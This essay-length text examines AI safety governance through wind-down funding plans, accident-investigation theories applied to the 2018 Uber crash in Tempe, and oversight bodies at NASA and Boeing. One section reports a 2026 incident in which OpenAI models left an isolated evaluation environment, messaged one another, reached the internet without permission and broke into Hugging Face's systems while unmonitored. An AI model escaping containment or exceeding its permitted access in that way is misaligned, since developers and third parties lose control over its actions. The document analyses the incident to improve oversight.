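Finding a fault does not repair the other copies, though. If 60% of operators install a fix, the other 40% stay exposed, and anyone who wants the model for harmful purposes has a reason not to install it. The history of open-source security software supports both sides of this argument. In 2014, researchers at Google and a Finnish company independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Their discovery led to a quick repair, but the flaw had been in released versions for two years, and some operators still had not installed the repair years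 later. OpenSSL also had very little funding, because many of the companies that depended on it assumed somebody else was paying for its maintenance.

An AI model is harder to repair than OpenSSL because somebody has to pay for retraining and new tests. Independent users can therefore substitute well for the developer if they have money, expertise and a reason to cooperate, as a group of hospitals might, but poorly if the person running the model is causing the harm.

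Releasing software can let people keep using a system after its maker withdraws it. Embodied, which made a children's robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. The robots were about to stop working because they relied on the company's servers. Embodied then released software that let owners run a replacement server. This helped families with some technical skill, but left them responsible for what the robot told their children.

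### The Argus II retinal implant

Some products are much harder for their users to take over. The Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight, gave limited artificial vision to people blinded by a disease of the retina. A camera on glasses sent images to a wearable processor, which turned them into signals for electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people received the company's retinal implants.

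Second Sight stopped making its retinal implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it nearly went out of business. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris investigated the effects for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022. Some implants kept working after the company withdrew, but users could no longer count on repairs, spare parts or the improvements they had expected. A broken processor could leave someone blind again with a useless device in the eye, and removing it would require another operation.

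Users also lost access to people who understood the device. When one patient needed a brain scan, the doctors could not get the advice they wanted from Second Sight about using an MRI machine with the implant. A knowledgeable engineer might have answered them in ten minutes. A company can preserve some of this help cheaply by publishing its technical documents and paying someone to answer questions after it stops selling a product.

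People can become strongly dependent on AI companions. CNA reported that Character.AI's active users spend an average of two hours a day talking to its chatbots. Users can export their data, but Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* warned that a downloaded copy may not preserve how a character behaves. A sudden closure would also remove the crisis pop-up when some users might be unusually distressed.

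When the vendor of a hospital's prediction tool closes, the effect depends on where the software runs. If the vendor hosts it, the tool disappears and the nurses know they must manage without it. If the hospital has installed its own copy, the tool keeps producing scores, but nobody is there to update it.

### How nuclear plants and banks prepare for closure

A nuclear plant stops earning money when it shuts, but its owner still has to dismantle it safely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires owners to show in advance that they can pay for this, commonly through a trust fund outside their control. They must report on this funding at least every two years while the plant operates, and more often as closure approaches. The money must be out of the owner's reach because a company in trouble will be tempted to spend it on staying in business.

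Such funds can still be too small. The British government had to put more than £10 billion into the fund for decommissioning the country's later nuclear stations, after estimated costs rose and investments earned less than expected. Regular reports give a regulator time to notice a shortfall, but costs that may not fall due for decades remain uncertain.

Banks need a plan as well as money, because customers depend on services, such as payments, that must not stop overnight. After the 2008 financial crisis, American law required the largest banks to write resolution plans, known as *living wills*, explaining how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. A plan has to identify the bank's critical operations and the staff, technology and contracts that support them. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the country's largest banks.

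The value of a plan in a real crisis is less certain. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse when it failed in 2023, but they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead. Preparation may still have given them more options. The case suggests that an AI company's plan should work for a hurried sale as well as an orderly closure, since many failing companies will try to sell first.

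### What a wind-down plan for AI would contain

An AI equivalent would combine a protected fund, like a nuclear plant's, with a list of critical operations, like a bank's. Much of it can be worked out from what went wrong, or nearly went wrong, at Character.AI.

| Part of the plan | What it has to settle | Character.AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | How little cash, or how few staff, sets the plan in motion | Managers feared for the company's survival weeks before it filed |
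| Money | Enough months of filtering, review and user support, out of creditors' reach | The company was losing at least $8 million a month |
| People | Named staff who stay until the end or train the buyer's team | Most staff moved to Disney, which let them keep the service running |
| Buyer's duties | Safeguards that any new owner must keep | The November contract contained none |
| Records | Past incidents, test sets and reasons for alert thresholds, with strict limits on personal data | The states and the company disputed the transfer of chats |
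| Order of closure | Stopping the model's output before its filters and reviewers | The company planned to close the platform if it found no operator |
| Notice | Time for users to export data and for deployers to find a replacement | Users could export their data during the sale |

The protected fund does not have to be large. If safety work costs *c* a month and the plan has to cover *T* months, the fund needs *c* × *T*, plus the cost of closing. Disney's hiring budget averages about $1 million a year per person, which is probably well above a safety reviewer's pay because the average includes AI researchers. Even at that rate, ten people for six months would cost $5 million, less than Character.AI lost in one month. Computing power for the filters would be extra, but a service that stopped generating replies and only let users download their chats would need very little.

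Once a model's weights have been released, a fund could pay someone to keep testing the model, publish warnings and offer repaired versions for several years, but it could not buy back the copies. A developer can also decide before release whether it would be acceptable for the model to circulate without upkeep, because some copies will receive none.

A compulsory fund would strain start-ups, which have little cash to set aside. A flat requirement could also favour the largest companies, which are the least likely to close suddenly. Regulators could scale the required amount to the number of users and how much they depend on the product, so that a small firm with a photo-editing tool would owe almost nothing.

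Existing laws cover parts of what a plan for closing or withdrawing an AI system would need. The EU AI Act requires member states to arrange for authorities to keep access to a high-risk system's technical documents if its provider goes bankrupt, but this does not provide for the system's upkeep. EU medical device rules require a manufacturer to give notice, normally six months ahead, if it expects an interruption or end of supply that could cause serious harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which is due to apply from December 2027, will require makers of many digital products to handle security flaws during a stated support period and to warn users before ceasing operations. None of these laws requires an AI company to fund its safety work after it runs out of money, and neither does California's law on frontier developers, which focuses on published safety frameworks and incident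 reports.

Voluntary commitments also leave gaps. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and in November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of such models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore restore a withdrawn model, but the promise ends if Anthropic closes. The leading developers may have private plans for running out of money, but none has published a funded plan for who would then keep its safeguards running.

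## How investigators trace accidents to organisations

After an accident, investigators can stop at the last person who made a mistake, or they can ask why an organisation depended so heavily on that person. How far they go depends partly on their theory of accidents, and it affects who has to change afterwards. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber, the ride-hailing company, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. The operator's mistake was easy to identify, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took 20 months to publish its full account of the company decisions that had left a single operator as the last protection.

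### Chains of events and layers of defence

In the oldest method, investigators arrange events in a chain, each triggering the next, and look for a link that somebody could have broken. This works well when a part breaks, because engineers can trace the failure and replace the part. But a chain has no natural beginning. Investigators who want to know why a driver looked away can stop at the phone or go on to the training, the shifts and the budget, and they tend to stop at something they know how to fix. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, calls this "root cause seduction". Finding a single cause gives an organisation an illusion of control, so it fixes the symptom and has the same accident again. Chains also poorly represent conditions that affect many events at once, such as a shortage of money.

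The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's protections as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are *active failures*, mistakes by front-line staff that take effect immediately. Others are *latent conditions*, such as a bad design or too few staff, which managers may have created years earlier. Reason's work gave investigators strong grounds to examine the organisation as well as the operator.

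The Swiss cheese picture is less useful for explaining why safeguards have holes, and organisations that use it may be tempted to add another safeguard after every accident. Kroll and colleagues object that it treats failures as random. At Bhopal, financial pressure had weakened several protections at once, so their failures were not random. This criticism applies more to the picture than to Reason, who wrote at length about how managers' decisions create latent conditions.

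### Perrow and the high-reliability school

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are both *interactively complex*, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody expects, and *tightly coupled*, meaning one problem leads quickly to the next, with little time to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

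Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. This and other readings misled the operators into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Adding more safety devices to a system like this may not help, because each one creates new interactions between parts. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and accept the risks of some other technologies only with tighter limits.

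By contrast, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run complex, fast-moving operations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, yet go for long periods without a disaster. The group called them *high-reliability organisations*. Their staff train constantly and check one another's work. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and on a carrier's deck even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

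Perrow's theory can lead investigators to overlook ordinary negligence. Perrow saw this danger and did not count Bhopal or Challenger as normal accidents, because managers had plenty of warning in both cases. The high-reliability researchers studied only organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. The organisations they studied also had generous budgets and years to practise with fairly stable equipment. An AI company that replaces its main model every few months has much less time to learn how each model fails.

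### Sagan's test of the two theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This looked like an easy case for the high-reliability school, because there had never been an accidental nuclear war. Sagan searched declassified records for events that had come close.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed the car's lights to stop them.

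Another case supported Perrow's warning about extra safety devices. The United States kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the station was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the crash had destroyed the station, or if a bomb had exploded, the accident could have been mistaken for the kind of attack the bomber was there to rule out.

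Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He added that military units hid or played down embarrassing errors, which limited what anyone could learn from them. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed organisations could avoid all errors, and that somebody still had to explain why none of these errors had led to war.

Neither side could prove its case conclusively, because a near miss is evidence of both danger and a successful recovery. The absence of war doesn't settle the debate either, because a clean record is weak evidence of low risk, as it was for the space shuttle before Challenger. Sagan's study is strongest as a warning against judging an organisation by its disasters alone, since the most useful evidence was in incident files that few people had read.

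### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought both schools relied too much on the idea of reliability, because a part can do exactly what its designers intended and still be dangerous. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she called for explanations that go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including organisational ones. Her resulting model, STAMP, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits.

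In STAMP, people, computer programs, managers and regulators can all be *controllers*. Each influences the level below and receives information back from it. A controller acts on its picture of the system, which Leveson calls a process model. If that picture is wrong or out of date, the controller may fail to take a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time or stop too soon. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that a model like STAMP is needed because most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete.

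*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) also describes CAST, the investigation method built on STAMP. Investigators define the loss and the hazard, draw the control structure, examine each controller, look for flaws in the structure as a whole, and then make recommendations. The NTSB did not use CAST in its Tempe investigation, but it collected most of the evidence the method requires.

### The crash in Tempe

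According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. It was travelling at about 44 mph at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road in front of it, where there was no crosswalk.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each switch it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. It recognised the danger with 1.2 seconds left, waited one second as designed, then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

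The loss was her death. In CAST, a hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss. Here, the hazard was a car heading for a person with nothing ready to brake. The corresponding safety requirement is that at least one of the software, the car's original safety equipment and the operator is always able to notice a person and stop the car in time.

The next step is to draw the control structure. The table lists its main controllers, starting with the one closest to the road.

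| Controller | Duty | What it had to go on | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's driving software | Avoid people and objects | Sensor readings from 5.6 seconds before impact | Predicted no collision until 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Warn the driver, then brake | Nothing, because it was off | Nothing |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | A clear view, but no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Looked down for about five of the last six seconds |
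| Supervisors | Enforce the rules, including a ban on phones | Video from a camera facing the operator | Rarely watched it |
| Uber's test managers | Judge whether the tests were safe | Past crashes, known phone violations, the software's limits | Cut the crew from two to one |
| State of Arizona | Oversee tests on its roads | No safety plans from companies | Let companies test without applying |
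| Federal road safety regulator | Set vehicle safety standards | Voluntary reports from some developers | Issued guidance but no standards for automated driving |

In this step, investigators have to list what went wrong and explain why each decision seemed sensible to the people who made it.

Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two companies said that both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for prioritising commands if both systems sent them. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction, in which a second safety device makes the first less predictable. But Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and setting priorities for the commands, which suggests that the organisation could have kept the protection if it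 had made the effort.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a motorised dummy.

Uber's engineers built in the one-second wait because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They expected the operator to handle a real emergency, but the software gave no alert when the wait began. They also limited how hard the car could brake, and did not design the software to brake hard when that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

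The effect of these limits can be estimated from the NTSB's figures. A car travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. With 1.2 seconds left, *v* was 19.3 metres per second and the woman was about 22 metres away. Police found that the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres. Uber's limit was 7, which gives 27 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have brought the car almost to a stop, but the software treated the crash as unavoidable and did not brake hard.

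Uber's managers had cut the crew in each car from two people to one in September and October 2017. Until then, one person watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made taking notes easier, so Uber combined the jobs, which also let it put more cars on the road. But the second person could also spot hazards the first missed, and their presence gave the first a reason to stay off the phone. Uber didn't replace these safety functions because nobody had included them in the job description.

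Supervisors could have seen the problem on video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually checked only after somebody reported a possible violation, so the true number of violations was probably higher. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, so watching ten minutes of video per operator each month would have taken each supervisor less than three hours a month. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

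The operator spent 34% of the moving time on the last trip looking down, having already completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. People become worse at watching an automated system as it fails less often, an effect known as *automation complacency*. Uber had trained its operators to keep their hands and feet near the controls, but had no effective way to keep them attentive. It had even rewarded this operator for good performance in late 2017, using criteria such as professionalism and initiative.

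Next, investigators look for flaws that several controllers share. In Tempe, people responsible for one protection relied on another that somebody else was weakening. The software's designers counted on an alert operator, managers removed the operator's partner, and supervisors waited for colleagues to report violations. Nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect. The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager, and so was responsible both for getting the tests done and for judging whether they were too dangerous.

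People also did not get information they needed. Uber taught its operators to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, and operators routinely saw them do so. Yet the software could not account for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might intend to cross. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, which may have made this problem seem less urgent than it was.

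Investigators then base their recommendations on these flaws. The NTSB told Uber to finish building a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing and to have experts review their plans, and asked the federal regulator to make safety reports compulsory and evaluate them. Uber had already restored the second operator, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, created a separate safety department, and allowed any employee to ask for testing to stop.

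CAST also requires someone to check later whether the changes worked. Uber expected to complete its safety management system by 2024. It sold the self-driving business to Aurora in early 2021, so nobody could find out whether the reforms would have lasted at Uber years after the crash.

### What a chain of events would have left out

A chain-of-events account would have been shorter and still accurate: a pedestrian crossed where she should not have, the software misclassified her, the operator was looking at a phone, and the car hit her. The obvious remedies would have been to dismiss the operator, enforce the phone ban and improve the classifier. Those remedies would have left the next operator alone in the same kind of car, with Volvo's braking switched off and nobody watching the video.

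The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

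The crash would probably not have happened without the operator's distraction, but the same is true of at least one company decision. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to respond, which would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. That is a good argument for putting the operator first among the causes, but Volvo's automatic braking, which the company had disabled, would probably have prevented the crash too. The company's decisions matter more for prevention, since dismissing one operator changes the behaviour of one person in 254.

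An investigator using Reason's layers would have seen Uber's decisions, but not necessarily how each group relied on the others. Perrow's theory fits the conflict between the two braking systems but not much else, because a distracted operator and a jaywalking pedestrian were both foreseeable. A high-reliability researcher would have noticed that Uber had few of the Berkeley habits, but would have needed something like CAST to explain why.

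### The same questions about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The loss was the intrusion, and the hazard was a set of models skilled at attacking computers, running unmonitored behind a single barrier that turned out to have gaps. As in Tempe, the organisation had switched off normal protections for a test and relied heavily on those that remained.

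OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains part of this. OpenAI had monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the standing instructions, automated reviewer and classifiers that protect its commercial products. Tests after the incident suggest that the missing safeguards mattered. When OpenAI gave a model the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, its tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation could fall by a factor of more than 100.

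OpenAI used weaker safeguards because it wanted to find out what the models could do. That is a fair reason to remove a filter that would make a model refuse the task, but a poor reason to leave out a monitor, which can watch a model without restricting it. More importantly, OpenAI's post did not explain why it monitored most of the work of its internal coding agents but not these tests of attacking skills.

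OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings shows a gap in feedback like the one at Uber. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal software service, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. They treated the event as a software security fault, although it was also evidence about how the models behaved.

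That was a reasonable repair for the problem they thought they had, but in STAMP's terms, their process model was wrong. Adding more engineers to the response might not have helped unless one of them had known what the other team saw in May.

The table sets out what a CAST investigator would still need to find out.

| Question | What OpenAI has published | What the record does not answer |
|---|---|---|
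| Why did nobody monitor the evaluations? | Monitors covered many advanced training runs and most internal coding-agent work, but not these evaluations | Who decided this and why, and whether anyone revisited it as the models improved |
| Why did May's warning not reach July's leaders? | One team had seen the behaviour, but the leaders did not know its significance | Whether the team reported it, to whom, and what the rules required |
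| Who let the evaluations resume? | They resumed after security repairs | Who approved this, and whether a deadline influenced the decision |
| Who could have stopped them? | New rules clarify who can stop a run or approve a restart | What the old rules said, and whether staff understood them |
| Did managers have enough people and money for this work? | Nothing specific | Staffing, workload and competing priorities before July |

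OpenAI says it is still reviewing the procedures behind its response, which may provide some answers. An outside investigator would be more likely to find answers that are uncomfortable for the company. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what the models had done inside the two companies' networks, and OpenAI (2026) described the task of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, as assessing the models' behaviour. Neither task covered how managers had made their decisions.

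The outside review was also limited in scope and length. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that it covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Both the warning in May and the response on 5 July fell outside that week. BeSpacific (2026), which reposts METR's account under the same title, gives the time on OpenAI's premises as six days in total for three people. The reviewers learned a lot about the agents in that time, but the public still depends on OpenAI's own account of the organisational causes. In Tempe, by contrast, a government body published its own findings about the company.

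### Objections to organisational explanations

Investigators know the outcome, so a warning that was one of many at the time can look unmistakable afterwards. This *hindsight bias* is a serious problem for any method that searches years of decisions for flaws. CAST investigators try to reduce it by asking what each person knew at the time and why the decision made sense to them. This helps, but the investigators still know the outcome. They should also check how often the same conditions led to no harm. OpenAI's staff, for example, may often have resumed tests after similar security repairs without harm. If so, the decision to resume the evaluations in July would look less careless, though the procedure behind it might still need changing.

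A second investigator might draw a different control structure. One could leave out Arizona, and another could include the city of Tempe, which had built a brick pattern that looked like a path in the median beside the crash site. Leveson replies that a chain of events also depends on the analyst, but hides the choice of where to stop. A control structure at least lets others see what is missing. Her reply would be stronger with good evidence that separate teams using CAST reach similar conclusions. Investigators could test this by giving two teams the same files and comparing their recommendations.

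Managers often complain that CAST produces a long list of causes without ranking them by importance. Leveson resists ranking them because organisations tend to fix the first cause and neglect the rest. Also, when causes interact, there is no correct way to divide their combined effect between them, as with the staff cuts and extra reports at Twitter. The changes Uber made after the crash present the same problem. Uber removed the one-second wait and let braking build up four times as fast. On the earlier figures, braking at once within the old limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph. The faster build-up alone, after a one-second wait, would have made almost no difference. Together, the two changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

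But an organisation with money for two repairs still has to choose. It can rank combinations of remedies instead of causes, by estimating how many different accidents each combination would prevent and what it would cost. Volvo's 20 simulated crossings are a small example of how to make such an estimate.

American transport law separates accident investigation from the punishment of individuals. This addresses some critics' fear that tracing accidents to organisations excuses the people involved. The NTSB does not assign blame, and its accident reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but courts can still punish a negligent driver. AI companies have no comparable arrangement, so an engineer who explains frankly why a team ignored an alert may be creating evidence that opposing lawyers can use in court.

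The most practical objection to CAST is that it takes time and knowledge. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, studied the method in healthcare, where preventable harm affects around 6% of patients. Wong considered CAST more effective than the usual analyses, which often blame front-line staff, but found that a lack of time and knowledge limited its use. A hospital can't fully investigate every medication error, but it can record all of them briefly and keep CAST for the worst cases and for near misses that keep recurring.

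### How rarely anyone audits AI organisations

Investigators can also audit an organisation before an accident, checking who is responsible for each safeguard and whether warnings reach them. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes, published a consensus on research priorities. They concluded that such audits of systems and organisations are not common in AI. They also wrote that established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and called for research into the internal processes that leave safeguards missing or too weak. Their conclusion about audits rests on expert judgement rather than a count, but the contributors included people at the companies that would know of private audits.

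Some groups are starting to fill the gap. Carnegie Mellon University's *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025), a presentation by security researchers, proposed using CAST on AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents clearly defy their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones more deeply. METR mainly wants to know why the models acted as they did. Investigators with the same access could also ask who decided to leave the evaluations unmonitored, and what that person knew at the time.

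## Arrangements meant to keep safety work going

An audit may reveal that a safeguard has lost its staff, but someone needs the power to restore them. Organisations have tried to secure that power through safety offices that managers can't overrule, approvals that expire, laws, outside assessors, and protection for people who report mistakes. AI companies and regulators are now borrowing these arrangements from older industries, where many weakened over the years.

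### NASA's safety offices before the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. NASA had reformed its safety organisation after losing Challenger in 1986, and it told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that this was not true in practice. Safety staff had not challenged the belief that foam strikes were harmless, and the shuttle programme decided for itself how much safety oversight it needed.

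A manager who controls a safety office's budget can weaken the office without overruling it, because a smaller office has less time to find problems. Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but the offices depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. The reforms after the Challenger accident did not change this. Government auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA had not introduced it by 2003.

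Outside reviewers were not a reliable check either. In November 1996 an advisory panel approved a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work from NASA to a private company. Experienced engineers then changed jobs, and NASA lost much of its expertise. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the desire to cut costs was weakening the programme's ability to manage risk. The panel may have been right about the shuttle in 1996, but it reviewed the contract before the effects appeared.

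The Columbia board wanted an independent technical authority to set safety requirements and decide on exceptions, so that managers responsible for cost and schedule could not waive the requirements. It expected NASA staff to resist its recommendations. According to the aviation journalist Warwick, the board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

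The board's main evidence came from organisations that already had independent authorities. In the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, project managers do not control safety requirements or the money for them, and the director serves for at least eight years. The programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record is statistically consistent with an accident rate as high as one per 1,800 reactor-years, but it is far longer than the shuttle's. Of the US Air Force launches independently checked by the Aerospace Corporation, about 2.9% failed, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. The two groups may have flown different rockets, so the checks probably explain only part of the gap. The board also looked only at organisations that had done well, which is a weakness of the high-reliability research too.

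### A simulation of NASA's independent authority

After the Columbia shuttle accident, NASA introduced an independent technical authority. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) used a simulation to study whether it would last. Their model had nine connected parts, including ones for the authority, the launch rate, safety staffing, the ageing of the shuttles and how well NASA learned from incidents. They ran it 200 times over a simulated period of about 80 years, randomly varying the authority's characteristics by up to 30% in either direction.

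In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, but its influence slowly declined because managers came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work. In the other runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then lost almost all of it.

The collapse began when the authority had too few staff or too little support to keep up with its investigations. Staff rushed the work, so their fixes were less effective and more incidents added to the backlog. Once accidents began, managers gave safety more money, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use it well. Its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

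The design had another weakness. The senior engineers who made the authority's decisions had their own budget and line of management, but they relied on analysis by colleagues who also worked on ordinary projects under the usual deadline pressure.

Dulac and colleagues found that a rising number of waivers is a late warning, noticeable only when risk is already climbing fast. The number of incidents under investigation rose earlier. The authority's ability to recruit the best engineers was another early sign, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. An AI company could track how many of its strongest researchers ask to join the safety team and how many ask to leave.

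The 75% figure is not a forecast, because the researchers based the model on interviews, accident reports and their own experience of NASA, and a range wider than 30% could have given a different share. The more useful finding is that modest differences in staffing and support can make the difference between success and collapse. The authority looked successful at first in both cases, so its early results would not have shown whether it would succeed or collapse. NASA reorganised the authority soon afterwards, so nobody could test the simulation against the original design.

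*Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) argues that changes to structures and procedures tend not to last if an organisation's values and pressures stay the same. It gives NASA's reforms after the Challenger accident as an example.

### Delegated oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator outside the organisation should be harder to weaken, but it may rely on the organisation's own employees to do some of its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

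Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. It contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's control surface from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not know about the change.

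Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. At least four delegates knew this, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the delegates who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

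Delegation can work. American airlines relied on it for years and had an excellent safety record, and delegates know an aircraft better than most government inspectors could. But Boeing decided its delegates' pay and promotion, and the FAA had too few people to notice when delegates stayed silent. Congress tightened the rules in 2020. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with its delegates, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs.

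### Approvals that expire

A safety case should explicitly state assumptions like Boeing's about the pilots' response, and what must happen if they prove false. An AI company might argue, for example, that its staff can handle alerts quickly enough as long as at least 14 reviewers are on duty and no more than 60 alerts arrive an hour. If either condition fails, the approval should lapse until somebody has reviewed it.

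The European Union has adopted part of this idea in its Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for a developer to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has to update its report.

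Fixed review dates alone are weak protection. Suppose a safety case depends on eight assumptions, each of which fails once every four years on average. At least one is likely to fail within six months. With annual reviews, the safety case would be out of date 57% of the time, by the formula for hidden faults in a safeguard. Reviews every six months would reduce this to 37%. If automatic triggers immediately caught and corrected four out of five failures, the safety case would be out of date 18% of the time with annual reviews and 9% with reviews every six months, so adding the triggers would help much more than doubling the number of reviews.

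Work also needs to stop by default when an approval expires, so that whoever wants to continue has a reason to complete the review on time. If work can continue anyway, the expiry date is only a reminder, and managers can renew the approval as routinely as NASA waived its launch restriction before the Challenger accident.

Companies can also rewrite the conditions. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had dropped this promise in a revision before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model at the third level. Anthropic's main version history did not mention the change, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one defined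 the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. The original promise had also included tests to warn that a model was approaching that level.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider about the 2026 version, points out that the company had always kept the right to revise its policy. Some flexibility is sensible, because a rule written in 2023 may suit the models of 2026 poorly. If a company applied each revision only to models whose training had not yet begun, it would keep most of that flexibility but could not relax a rule for a model that was about to break it.

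A safety case can also be worthless from the start. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Its safety case should have identified the fire hazard. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people who wrote the safety case had left over 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Many people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they collected documents to support what they already believed.

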